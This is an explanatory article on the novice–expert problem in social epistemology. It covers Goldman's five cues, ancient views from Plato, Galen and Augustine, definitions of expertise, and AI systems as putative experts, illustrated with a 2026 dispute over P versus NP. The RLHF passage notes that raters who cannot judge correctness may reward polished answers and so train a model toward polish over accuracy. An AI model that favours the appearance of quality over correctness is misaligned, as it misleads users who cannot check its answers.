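# The novice–expert problem: how a layperson can decide which expert to trust

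## What is the novice–expert problem?

The novice–expert problem is how a person who lacks knowledge of a field can decide which of its experts to believe. Patients face it when two doctors recommend different treatments, and jurors face it when each side in a trial calls its own scientist. A novice, or layperson, here means someone who has no opinions in a field, or none they can rely on to judge its experts. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. Plato asked whether a man could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its current form in 2001.

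### Two experts on P and NP

Late in 2026 two computer scientists disagreed in public about P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow, one of the two, illustrates the question with Facebook. If someone lists 300 users and claims that they are all friends with each other, a computer can easily check the claim by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group from scratch that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, so that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, but nobody has proved it.

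Scott Aaronson, who like Fortnow studies how much computation different problems require, wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever," that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Eight days later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that he too thinks P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", though he would be happy to be wrong. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so the two men agree about the answer but disagree about how near a proof is. Their forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because Aaronson gives no date, but on any ordinary reading of "not far" at most one of them is right.

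Both were reacting to the same events. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. The next day, OpenAI released proofs that there are limits to how fast any method can multiply matrices or compute Fourier transforms, two basic operations in computing. Results like these, which show that no method can beat a certain speed, are called lower bounds, and P ≠ NP would also be one. Aaronson had never expected the bound on matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, so he revised his sense of what was within reach when an AI system proved it.

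In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow also praised the new theorem, calling it the most important complexity result of the year so far. But the theorem concerns algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply. He suspects these may be much weaker than ordinary computation, because a fast randomized test can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the matching question about even a very shallow logical circuit (can any input make its output true?) is as hard as anything in NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and Fortnow points out that nobody really understands why neural networks can do what they do. He compares aiming language models at the problem to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A month earlier, in *Another Step Towards Optiland*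 (2026), he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but made an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs techniques that AI will not find on its own.

Studying the subject would at best make a reader a third party to this dispute. They would need years to learn what algebraic circuits are, why the test for zero matters, and what to make of Aaronson's remark that the new proofs use a technique that should get them past a well-known obstacle called the natural proofs barrier. Even then, they would have no theorem to check, because the disputed claim is a forecast. Both men already have the training and neither disputes the new proofs, but they still disagree about the forecast.

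Shortcuts have the same problem. A commenter signing as Patrick objected under Fortnow's post that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the best way to pack spheres. A proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, which must have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually found one. A novice can follow this comparison but cannot tell whether ruling out all arrangements of spheres is much like ruling out all algorithms. Good journalism does not solve this problem either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December that it remained open whether the VP ≠ VNP result had any implications for P versus NP.

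### Goldman's question

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can make justified judgements about the relative credibility of rival experts while remaining novices. With enough time and talent, a novice might become an expert and judge the dispute on its merits, but Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability will prevent this before the novice has to decide, as is usually the case for patients and voters.

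Goldman's question is also comparative, in that the novice needs only grounds for giving one expert's view more credence than the other's, and need not accept either outright. A coin toss would not provide such grounds, because a novice who happened to back the right expert that way would have a true belief but no justification for it. Goldman uses "expert" to mean a putative expert, someone who claims expertise or whom others credit with it, because the novice can't be sure that either speaker is a real one. What makes someone a real expert is a separate question, on which philosophers and sociologists disagree.

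Goldman attributes the novice's difficulty to the kinds of statements experts make. Esoteric statements, such as "algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones", belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot check whether they are true. Exoteric statements, such as "Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same theorem within hours of each other", lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them, either immediately or later.

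Novices do not understand some esoteric statements. Most people will not understand Fortnow's report that the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix needs algebraic circuits of size 2<sup>Ω((log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>)</sup>. Other esoteric statements are in plain English but no easier to assess. Every reader knows what Fortnow means when he writes that there are no good approaches to P versus NP, but hardly any can say whether he is right. Statements of this second kind are perhaps more likely to mislead novices, who can easily mistake understanding a sentence for being able to judge it.

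Novices have trouble judging an expert's premises, and Goldman notes that they are also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. In the P versus NP dispute, both men accept that VP ≠ VNP, and their disagreement is almost entirely about what it indicates about the harder problem. A novice who took the theorem on trust, and even verified that a computer had checked the proof, would still not know whose inference to follow.

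### Jurors and colleagues

Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no prior beliefs about who committed it, or only hunches that deserve no weight. The juror can still find reasons to believe one witness over the other. Other people may confirm that one witness was at the scene and the other was across town. An eye test may show that one of them could not have recognized a face at the distance in question. This evidence concerns whether the witnesses had the opportunity and ability to see what they say they saw, rather than the crime itself.

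Goldman then asks whether a novice can do anything similar with an intellectual expert. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Every juror knows from daily life that seeing something takes open eyes, enough light and a clear line of sight. A novice has no such everyday knowledge of what puts someone in a good position to forecast progress in complexity theory, and so has to find it out.

Experts are in a much better position to judge each other. Goldman draws here on the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who in 1993 described how scientists decide how much authority to grant their peers. In what Kitcher calls direct calibration, scientists compare a colleague's claims with their own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, they rely on the opinions of other colleagues, whom they have already assessed directly. Both methods start from the scientists' own views about the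 field. Aaronson can compare Fortnow's argument about algebraic circuits with his own beliefs about them, but a novice has no such beliefs to compare it with.

Goldman concedes that the difference between novices and experts is one of degree. Experts, too, sometimes can't form an opinion of their own. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some of the landmark proofs in his own field, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, even after hearing the authors lecture on it. He writes that one sometimes has to trust the authors and the other people who have, hopefully, read the paper. Other proofs depend on results from neighbouring subfields that he has to accept. Even a professor of complexity theory is a novice about a fair amount of mathematics, so the problem affects experts as well as the general public.

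### Is lay trust blind?

One response is that the novice has no rational way to choose. The philosopher John Hardwig, in two papers from 1985 and 1991 that Goldman discusses, held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. (In the later paper he first writes "at least partially blind", then drops the qualification.) He still thought that people can come to know things by taking an expert's word. But laypeople do not have the expert's reasons. They usually lack some or all of the premises, cannot judge how well the premises support the conclusion, and do not know most of the objections or the replies to them. If their trust is blind, it is hard to see how it could be rationally justified, even when it yields knowledge.

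Other philosophers have argued that trust can be reasonable without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Tyler Burge (1993) held that a person is entitled to accept what they are told if they understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Richard Foley (1994) likewise held that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information about their reliability. Goldman suspects that they adopt such principles partly because the alternative seems hopeless. If hearers had to establish from personal observation that people generally speak the truth, it seems that neither children nor adults would have enough evidence. Goldman is not entirely convinced of this. A small child hears people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano and can see that they are looking at what they describe, so perhaps even a child has decent evidence that speakers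 tend to know what they are talking about. But he does not press the suggestion, because the novice's problem does not depend on it.

Suppose Burge and Foley are right, and a reader has a default right to believe Aaronson and the same right to believe Fortnow. If the reader can see that their claims cannot both be true, the reader is not entitled, all things considered, to believe both. The default applies equally to each speaker, so it gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, the reader has to learn something about the speakers or about what other people think.

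Information about a speaker often affects whether we should believe a claim, even when we learn nothing about the subject itself. Goldman imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether to believe it depends partly on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child. Or suppose you are resting in a parked car with your eyes shut, listening to someone nearby describe the passing traffic. You have every reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

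This is the basis of Goldman's answer to Hardwig. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion (*R*) and still have different reasons (*R*\*) for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than the rival. Trust based on *R*\* is indirect but not blind. Goldman argues that it is possible for novices to have such reasons, and that Hardwig passed over this possibility too quickly. He does not claim that novices always have them or that they are easy to get.

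Goldman lists five places where a novice might look for them, without insisting that the list is complete. Each supplies cues, that is, evidence about the experts and not about the disputed question itself:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views;
- agreement from additional putative experts on one side or the other;
- appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including the appraisals behind degrees and other formal credentials;
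- evidence of the experts' interests and biases in relation to the question;
- the experts' track records, meaning how their past answers compare with what turned out to be true.

Philosophers dispute how far ordinary people can actually use these cues, and Neil Levy is among the doubters.

### When the putative experts are AI systems

Hardwig argues that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend this point to AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. They ask when and on what basis people should trust the information these agents provide. People may depend on several layers of agents, since an agent that answers a question may itself rely on other agents.

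Experts face this problem too. Aaronson thinks it might take years for people to understand the proofs that AI systems are now producing. In the meantime, he assumes that any proof coming directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. He has good reason to, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their results with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But most of what people ask AI systems for, such as a forecast of when someone will prove P ≠ NP, comes with no such certificate.

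The problem also arises when developers train these systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers raters will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Raters can judge a polite email for themselves, but when a question in medicine or mathematics is beyond them, they are novices choosing between two putative experts. Unlike the verdict of Goldman's juror, their choices affect how the expert answers in future. A rater who cannot tell which answer is correct and picks the more polished one helps train the model to give polished answers.

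Users meet the problem more directly when two AI systems give them conflicting answers. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how social epistemology should treat AI. Hauswald calls the human version the "subject/2-EA" problem, where EA stands for epistemic authority. Bell regards the two as nearly identical, except that most philosophers think testifying requires an intention to communicate, and he presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. He proposes reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers wherever the resemblance is close enough to support the conclusion. If he is right about intentions, it is unclear whether a default right to believe what people tell us covers a chatbot's output. A user with a single chatbot might then need evidence of its reliability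 before believing it, whereas Burge and Foley would let them take a human speaker's word.

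## How did ancient writers think a true expert could be recognized?

Ancient writers often put the question in terms of doctors. No Greek city licensed physicians, so anyone could set up as one, and a patient who chose badly might die. Plato's *Charmides*, from the early fourth century BC, opens with Socrates posing as a doctor. Charmides, a young Athenian, has been waking up with a heavy head. His guardian Critias summons him to meet a doctor and suggests that Socrates pretend to know a cure. Socrates agrees, and tells Charmides that the remedy is a leaf that works only with a charm he learned from a Thracian doctor. Charmides offers to write the charm down.

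### Why only a doctor can test a doctor

The talk then turns to temperance, the virtue of self-control and good sense. Critias defines it as a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself and the lack of it. Someone with this knowledge would apparently be an ideal judge of experts, able to tell who knows what without having to learn medicine or building first. Socrates argues (170a–171c) that there could be no such judge. In Tsouna's translation, *Charmides, or On Temperance* (2022), the argument goes roughly as follows:

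1. Each science has its own subject. People know health through medicine, and building through the builder's art.
2. Someone who has only the science of science can therefore tell at most that another person knows something, and not what that person knows.
3. To find out whether someone is a doctor, an examiner has to look at what medicine deals with, which is health and disease, and not at anything outside it.
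4. The examiner must then ask whether what the candidate says about health is true and whether what he does about it is right.
5. Nobody can answer either question without knowing medicine.
6. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and the same holds for every other art.

Socrates makes the odd remark that doctors know nothing about medicine. The classicist Malcolm Schofield found this part of the argument so hard to follow that in 1973 he proposed changing the Greek text. Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, a thesis on Socratic wisdom, thinks the text can stand. On this reading, "medicine" means medical knowledge, and Critias has reserved the study of knowledge for temperance. The examiner should therefore talk to the candidate about diseases, because the candidate claims to understand them.

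The argument depends mostly on step 5, which denies that a patient can check anything inside medicine, such as whether a fever has gone down. Socrates puts this step as a question, and Critias accepts it at once. The argument also depends on step 3, which rules out evidence from outside medicine, such as who taught the candidate. Most of the other ancient proposals for recognizing experts rely on rejecting one of these two steps.

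In her commentary on the passage, *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)*, Tsouna (2022) defends the conclusion by narrowing it. Laypeople do judge doctors from experience, sometimes with good reasons. On her reading, Socrates is asking about a more demanding kind of judgement, one that is reliable and rests on expertise, and it may well be true that only fellow experts can make it. If so, the argument leaves open the question that interests Goldman, who credits Plato with posing the novice's problem directly. A patient might have better grounds for believing one doctor than another without being able to examine either as a colleague would.

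Goldman got the reference from the philosopher Scott LaBarge, who wrote the paper *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997). Goldman cites LaBarge and Jyl Gentzler in suggesting that Plato's word *technē*, which translators often translate as "knowledge", is better understood here as "expertise".

### Could Socrates test anyone?

The argument is awkward for Socrates himself, who spent much of his life questioning people who claimed to understand virtue while insisting that he did not understand it. Gentzler (1995) takes from the passage the general principle that only someone who has mastered a discipline can tell who knows it. If Socrates is sincere about his ignorance, it seems he cannot test anyone's claim to moral expertise. Tsouna raises the same difficulty. Gentzler thinks it can be resolved by looking more closely at what Socrates requires for knowledge and for mastery of an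 art.

Exposing a pretender may take less knowledge than identifying an expert. On Rasmussen's reading, Socrates's questioning shows only that someone's beliefs are incomplete or inconsistent. A listener can notice that a general has contradicted himself about courage without knowing what courage is. But a pretender with a consistent story would pass this test, and a real expert who is bad at explaining things might fail it.

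Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, a dissertation on Plato's dialogues, is more optimistic. He argues that Socrates is an expert in recognizing experts, with a decision procedure derived from a general view of expertise. Plato offers some material for such a view. In the *Gorgias* (465a), Socrates says that someone who practices a real art can explain the nature of the things they deal with and the causes of what they do. A layperson could at least notice that a healer has no explanation to offer. Deciding whether an explanation is correct is harder, and step 5 applies again.

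Socrates also asks what the ability to recognize experts would be worth (171d–173d). He imagines a city where nobody could get away with posing as a doctor, a navigator or a general. People would be healthier and safer at sea, with better shoes and genuine fortune-tellers. Yet he doubts that they would be happy, since happiness would depend on knowledge of good and evil, which none of these experts has. A patient today could be certain of having found the best surgeon and still be unsure whether a few more months of life were worth the operation.

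### The orator and the trainer

In the *Gorgias* (456–459), Plato considers what happens when people who know no medicine choose a doctor. The orator Gorgias says he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept a drug or an operation when his brother could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor went to any city and argued before the assembly over which of them to appoint as physician, the orator would win.

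In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to accept that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor about health only "in a crowd", meaning among people who don't know medicine, because he would hardly persuade doctors. So someone ignorant of medicine can be more persuasive than someone who knows it, provided the audience is ignorant too. The orator needs only a technique for making such an audience think he knows more than the experts. Gorgias is unembarrassed by this and remarks that it is convenient to match the specialists without learning their arts.

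This depends on a distinction between teaching and persuading that Plato draws in the same dialogue. *Socratic Self-Knowledge in Plato's Politics and Democratic Deliberation* (Arcand, 2024) explains that teaching requires a speaker who has knowledge and produces it in others, while persuading requires only that the audience end up with a belief. Novices may not be able to tell whether they have been taught or only persuaded. But Gorgias's story about his brother's patients shows that persuasiveness is not a sign of ignorance either, since he was recommending what the doctor had prescribed. The patients learned very little about medicine from his success. Researchers now run experiments on how far a persuasive manner misleads people.

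Plato's *Laches* comes closer to Goldman's version of the problem, because two apparent experts disagree. Lysimachus and Melesias want to know whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. The general Nicias recommends the training, but Laches, also a general, thinks little of it. He describes an instructor who got his fancy weapon stuck in the rigging of a passing ship. Lysimachus asks Socrates for the deciding vote.

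In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates refuses to settle a question about boys' education by majority vote. He says that if Melesias were choosing an exercise regime for his son, he would listen to the one person who had trained under a good trainer rather than to the majority. For Socrates, the real question is who knows how to care for the boys' characters. He asks anyone who claims to know to name their teachers, who should themselves be good people with a record of improving the young (*Laches* 185–187). Laches objects that some people become more skilled without teachers than others do with them. Socrates agrees, but says nobody should trust such people's claims without seeing some well-made examples of their work. In the *Gorgias* (514), he would put similar questions to anyone seeking a post as a public doctor, including whether any patient, slave or free, had ever recovered thanks to them.

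Asking about teachers means rejecting step 3, because the answer lies outside the field in dispute. Someone must also recognize that the teacher was good. Asking for past work avoids this problem when outsiders can see whether the work is sound. Anyone can see whether a pot leaks, but it is much harder to tell whether a young man has become better, or whether his teacher was the cause. Socrates admits that he fails both tests, since he never had the money to pay a teacher and has not discovered the art on his own.

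### What users can judge

*Experts in Politics* (Lane, 2024), a lecture on Socrates and Aristotle, opens with the philosopher David Estlund's question about life-and-death medical decisions: "what could be stupider than holding a vote?" Aristotle considers much the same objection in the *Politics* (III.11), where he discusses whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account. According to this objection, doctors should answer to doctors, and people who know geometry or navigation should choose the geometer or the ship's pilot.

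One of Aristotle's replies is that people with a general education in an art can judge it as well as its practitioners can. Another is that a crowd whose members pool what they know may judge better than experts, even if each member is a worse judge alone, so long as they are not too degraded. The reply most relevant to the novice is that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter does, and a dinner guest judges the meal better than the cook does.

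These examples count against step 5, at least for some arts. People who cannot build a house can still find out that the roof leaks. But the pilot is also an expert, in steering if not in carpentry, so only the householder and the guest are clearly laypeople. Aristotle also leaves patients off his list of users, although the objection mentioned doctors. A patient knows whether he feels better, but he usually does not know whether he would have recovered anyway. Critics of Greek medicine used this uncertainty against it. *On the Art*, a treatise in the Hippocratic collection, replies to people who attributed recoveries to luck on the grounds that many of the sick got well without a doctor.

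Plato compared politics to navigation and medicine. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* reports an objection from the philosopher Renford Bambrough, who said that Plato assumed, rather than showed, that experts can settle political questions the way they settle questions in those fields. If citizens disagree about where the ship should go, skill in sailing can't settle their disagreement.

### Galen's advice to patients

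Galen, a Greek doctor who treated emperors in second-century Rome, wrote *On Examinations by Which the Best Physicians Are Recognized* for laypeople. It survives only in an Arabic translation, which Albert Iskandar edited and put into English in 1988. Galen complains that rich Romans choose doctors who call on them in the morning, flatter them and keep them company at dinner. A doctor who spends his days this way has no time left for study.

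Galen would have patients look at how well a doctor predicts the course of an illness. If the doctor says that a fever will break on a certain day, the family can see whether it does, even if they don't know how he knew. Such a prediction is a medical claim that people without medical training can check once the day comes, so it is a direct counterexample to step 5. Goldman's answer to the novice's problem also relies on checkable predictions.

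Galen also wants to know whether a doctor has studied Hippocrates and the other great physicians of the past, and can give reasons for siding with one over another. This is much harder for a patient to judge, because following the answer would take some education. Galen considers results too, and thinks highly of doctors who can cure with drugs what others can treat only with surgery.

Galen describes a more dramatic test from his own early career. At a public gathering he cut open an ape, exposed its intestines and challenged the other doctors present to put them back. None would, so he did it himself. The high priest at Pergamum, his home city, then put him in charge of treating the gladiators, and Galen reports that far fewer of them died under his care than under his predecessors'.

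Galen was not a neutral guide, since his ideal doctor closely resembles Galen himself, and a reader who applied his tests would probably have hired him. The tests could still be good ones, but each has limits. A doctor may foresee a death without being able to prevent it, and surgical skill on an ape does not show that he can treat a fever. Even repeated correct predictions did not convince everyone. In *On Prognosis*, Galen complains that his rivals attributed his successes to divination.

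### Augustine's fool

In about 391, the North African theologian Augustine raised a more general doubt in *On the Profit of Believing*, addressed to his friend Honoratus. Honoratus followed the Manichaeans, a religious movement that promised to lead people to the truth by reason without first asking them to believe. Augustine thinks that most people are fools, meaning that they lack wisdom about God and human life, and that a fool would do best to follow someone wise. But in chapter 13 he asks how a fool can find such a person.

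He argues that signs do not help someone who does not know what they are signs of. A poor man can recognize gold in another man's hand because gold is visible to the eye. But a mind can see wisdom only if it has wisdom itself, so a fool cannot recognize it in anyone else.

Augustine's argument goes further than Socrates' argument about the doctor, because it seems to rule out every cue, not just tests that require medical knowledge. But his premise looks too strong. Someone who knows no medicine can learn from someone who does that a certain rash means measles. And Augustine concludes only that a fool cannot find a wise man with complete certainty, which leaves open whether a fool could have reasonable grounds for choosing one man over another.

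Augustine answers that only God can remove the difficulty. He says people must first believe on authority and become fit for understanding later. In chapter 16 he adds that authority moves people partly through miracles and partly through the number of its followers. A fool can observe both, so even Augustine relies on outward signs. But his answer is about religion, and it doesn't help a patient choose between two doctors.

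All five of Goldman's cues appear in some form in these works. Socrates asks about training and past results, and Galen adds predictions, reasoned argument and a warning about doctors who live by flattery. Augustine appeals to the number of people who hold a view, which Socrates had refused to treat as a guide. But none of them explains how a novice can learn which signs go with real knowledge. Galen's readers had to trust him that a doctor who knows Hippocrates is a better doctor, and Melesias could look for a man with a good trainer only if he already knew which trainers were good.

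## What makes someone an expert?

Which signs are a good guide to expertise depends on what expertise is. Goldman leaves aside violinists and billiards players, whose expertise is mostly skill, and concentrates on people who know things. His definition of such experts is "veritistic", meaning that it refers to truth. As a first pass, an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, or both, than the vast majority of people. (The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who treat expertise as socialization into a group, allow that everyone might be an expert at some things.)

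Being better informed than most people isn't enough to make someone an expert, because they could still know very little. If nearly everyone is badly confused about a subject, someone who avoids a few of the common mistakes is hardly an expert. Goldman therefore adds an absolute threshold, a substantial body of true beliefs, though he admits that its size is very vague. An expert must also be able to answer new questions, either by knowing which parts of their information are relevant and how to use them, or by knowing how to find the answer in an outside source such as a database. Someone who had memorized a medical encyclopedia but could not apply it to a patient would fail this test.

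Goldman also distinguishes between primary and secondary questions. Primary questions are the ones researchers in a field mainly want to answer, such as whether P equals NP. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. If two people know the literature equally well but hold opposite views on the primary questions, only the one who is largely right is an expert in this sense. Goldman concedes that many people would call both experts, so he allows a weak sense in which knowing the answers to the secondary questions is enough.

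The weak sense of "expert" is useful in deeply divided fields. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that there is no consensus on the morality of abortion, but wide agreement that the central issues include the rights of the mother and whether fetuses are persons. A novice could learn this from either side. But choosing between the sides requires an expert in the strong sense, and it is much easier to find out who has read the literature than who has drawn the right conclusion from it.

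### Ptolemy and the phrenologist

Ptolemy, the leading astronomer of the second century, believed that the sun goes round the earth. He was largely wrong about how the heavens are arranged, so by Goldman's strong criterion he seems not to have been an expert on the subject. The same would be true of many of the best scientists of the past.

In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann argues that Ptolemy was an expert in his own time, but that Franz Gall, the phrenologist who judged people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, never was. Grundmann compares people with their contemporaries, so Ptolemy only had to be more competent than most people of his time. The absolute threshold excludes Gall, because nobody can competently judge personality from a skull.

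A single threshold may not be able to count Ptolemy as an expert and exclude Gall. The philosopher Iskra Fileva seems to apply a stricter standard to past thinkers in *What Do Experts Know?*. Democritus may have had more true beliefs about matter than any other ancient Greek of his day, but Fileva denies that this would make him an expert on what matter is made of. Ptolemy qualifies most easily if his field is predicting where the planets will appear, which he did fairly well with a false model. Gall did respectable work on the anatomy of the brain. Whether each man counts as an expert therefore depends partly on how one describes his field. A novice in Ptolemy's Alexandria could have had excellent reasons to trust him about the next eclipse, but those reasons would have given much weaker support to the belief that the earth stands still.

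### Having the answers without doing the work

Defining expertise by counting beliefs causes other problems. Suppose a layperson has ten beliefs about complexity theory, four of them false, and a professor has ten thousand, a hundred of them false. Experts therefore need not have fewer false beliefs than most people. Grundmann argues that having fewer false beliefs isn't enough either, because a sceptic who refused to believe anything would then count as an expert. He revises the definition to require an ability to form many beliefs about a subject reliably.

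But he thinks that even this version has a fatal counterexample. Max can't do any advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers all his questions. Max can therefore find the true answer to almost any mathematical question by asking Andrew, and Goldman's definition seems to permit consulting an outside source. Yet Max is clearly not an expert. Requiring knowledge instead of true belief would not help, because Max can come to know the answers by taking Andrew's word for them.

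Max lacks the ability to work things out for himself. Fileva makes this ability a condition of expertise. For example, coffee connoisseurs have to be able to taste the coffee, and pathologists have to be able to examine the tissue. Fileva also requires deep understanding of the subject. Grundmann thinks this is too demanding, citing the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. (One could reply that, to do this so often, Ramanujan must have understood a great deal that he could not put into a proof.) Grundmann instead defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people at the time, reasons better from it, and as a result is competent enough in absolute terms.

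### Is an expert whoever people say is one?

Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if people widely believe they are an expert, whether or not they are one. Some philosophers would drop the distinction between having this reputation and being an expert, and say that being recognized as an expert makes someone one. This seems wrong, because charlatans can have excellent reputations, and Ramanujan was a mathematician before any institution recognized him. The view also risks being circular, since it defines an expert as someone with a reputation for being an expert. Defining an expert as someone with a reputation for judging better than most people would avoid the circularity, but such a reputation rests on beliefs about the person's ability, which can be mistaken.

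The case for requiring recognition is stronger for authority. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that nobody has expert authority unless the public appraises them as an expert. Watson (2025) sets out and rejects their argument in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*. They argue that fields such as medicine affect the public's interests and experts have a responsibility to serve those interests, so the public should have a say in whether they have done so. An epidemiologist nobody trusts cannot guide anyone through an epidemic, however good her models are.

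But her models would not get worse if the public stopped trusting her. Watson also thinks the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. The recognition view is of little use to a novice either, because someone deciding whether to trust a doctor learns nothing from hearing that the doctor will have authority if people like them trust her.

### Experts as helpers

Other philosophers define experts by what they can do for people. In 2018, Goldman and Christian Quast each defended a version of the view that an expert is someone who can help laypeople, for instance by giving them true answers. Michel Croce calls such accounts "novice-oriented" and prefers a "research-oriented" one, in which an expert is someone who can help a discipline make progress.

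Grundmann rejects defining expertise as either the ability to pass on truths to laypeople or the ability to contribute to a field. A brilliant researcher may be hopeless at explaining anything to laypeople, while someone who is mostly wrong about a subject can still pass on a few truths. An expert on the origin and quality of wines may contribute to no science, and mathematicians have helped biology make enormous progress without being experts in biology. Fileva agrees that experts need not be able to contribute to their field, since someone may understand a subject well enough to teach it at college but lack the creativity to add to it. Unlike Grundmann, Fileva thinks that anyone who can contribute is an expert.

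These definitions give a novice different things to look for. Suppose a patient's two doctors disagree about an operation. If expertise means having true beliefs, the patient should find out whose past judgements turned out to be true. If it is a capacity to help laypeople, a clear explanation is evidence of it. On Croce's account, important research is better evidence, even if patients can't understand it. On Grundmann's own definition, part of the task is easy, because any practising doctor has almost certainly seen more medical evidence than most people. It is harder to find out whether either doctor is reliable enough.

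Fileva doubts that laypeople can apply the definition directly, because they usually cannot tell who understands a field or forms beliefs independently. Their best option is to look at training, professional employment and recognition by other experts. This makes reputation relevant again as a sign of expertise, though not as what makes someone an expert.

### Authority or adviser?

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that one can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A novice who has found an expert therefore still has to decide how to treat what the expert says. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons. This is called preemption. One may still be aware of the replaced reasons. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires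 it may know that she is in a hurry, but she does not weigh this against the law.

The main argument for preemption is that it makes people more accurate. Suppose a doctor answers 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a patient answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the doctor will be right on about 36 of them. A patient who always follows the doctor gets 90 right. A patient who overrules the doctor in a random half of the disagreements loses 18 correct answers and gains 3, for a total of 75. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest, rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People pick green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

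Lackey replies that none of this requires anyone to set their own reasons aside. A patient who gave the doctor's opinion enough weight to always outweigh their own would also get 90 right. A patient might do even better by overruling the doctor only when certain that the doctor is wrong. If the patient did so in five of the 42 disagreements and was right in four, the total would rise to 93. But this helps only if the patient is usually right when certain, and a novice may not be. If the patient were right in only two of the five, the total would fall to 89.

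Lackey also asks what happens when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski accepts that a patient could stop regarding a physician as an authority if he prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life. But the patient can recognize this as absurd only by relying on existing beliefs about pills, which the physician's word was supposed to preempt. Like a default right to believe speakers, preemption also gives a novice no way to choose between two authorities who disagree.

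Grundmann still defends preemption. Patients who recognize that a doctor has considered more evidence than they have, and reasons better from it, have grounds for thinking that their own reasoning would only lead them astray. This argument is persuasive if the doctor has taken into account everything the patient knows, but less so if the patient stopped taking her tablets a month ago and the doctor doesn't know.

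Lackey thinks novices should treat every expert as an adviser and weigh the expert's opinion alongside other evidence, as jurors do with expert testimony. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague, who gave her no details. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but she cannot explain or defend it, so Lackey thinks she should not flatly assert it.

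Good advisers also explain things clearly, listen and keep an open mind, and a novice can often recognize these qualities without knowing who is right. But Lackey accepts that an adviser must be reliable too, and a good listener can give bad advice. Her account helps a patient find someone to think through an operation with, but it is much less help in judging which of two doctors is right about it.

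### Can an AI system be an expert?

Goldman's 2001 definition requires an expert to have beliefs, and it is controversial whether any AI system does. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks this is a reason to give up definitions of authority that require beliefs, because some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. He draws on Hauswald, who defines an authority by its function, as something in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. This seems reasonable as far as reliability goes, but counting AI systems as authorities does not show that they deserve every kind of trust people give to human ones.

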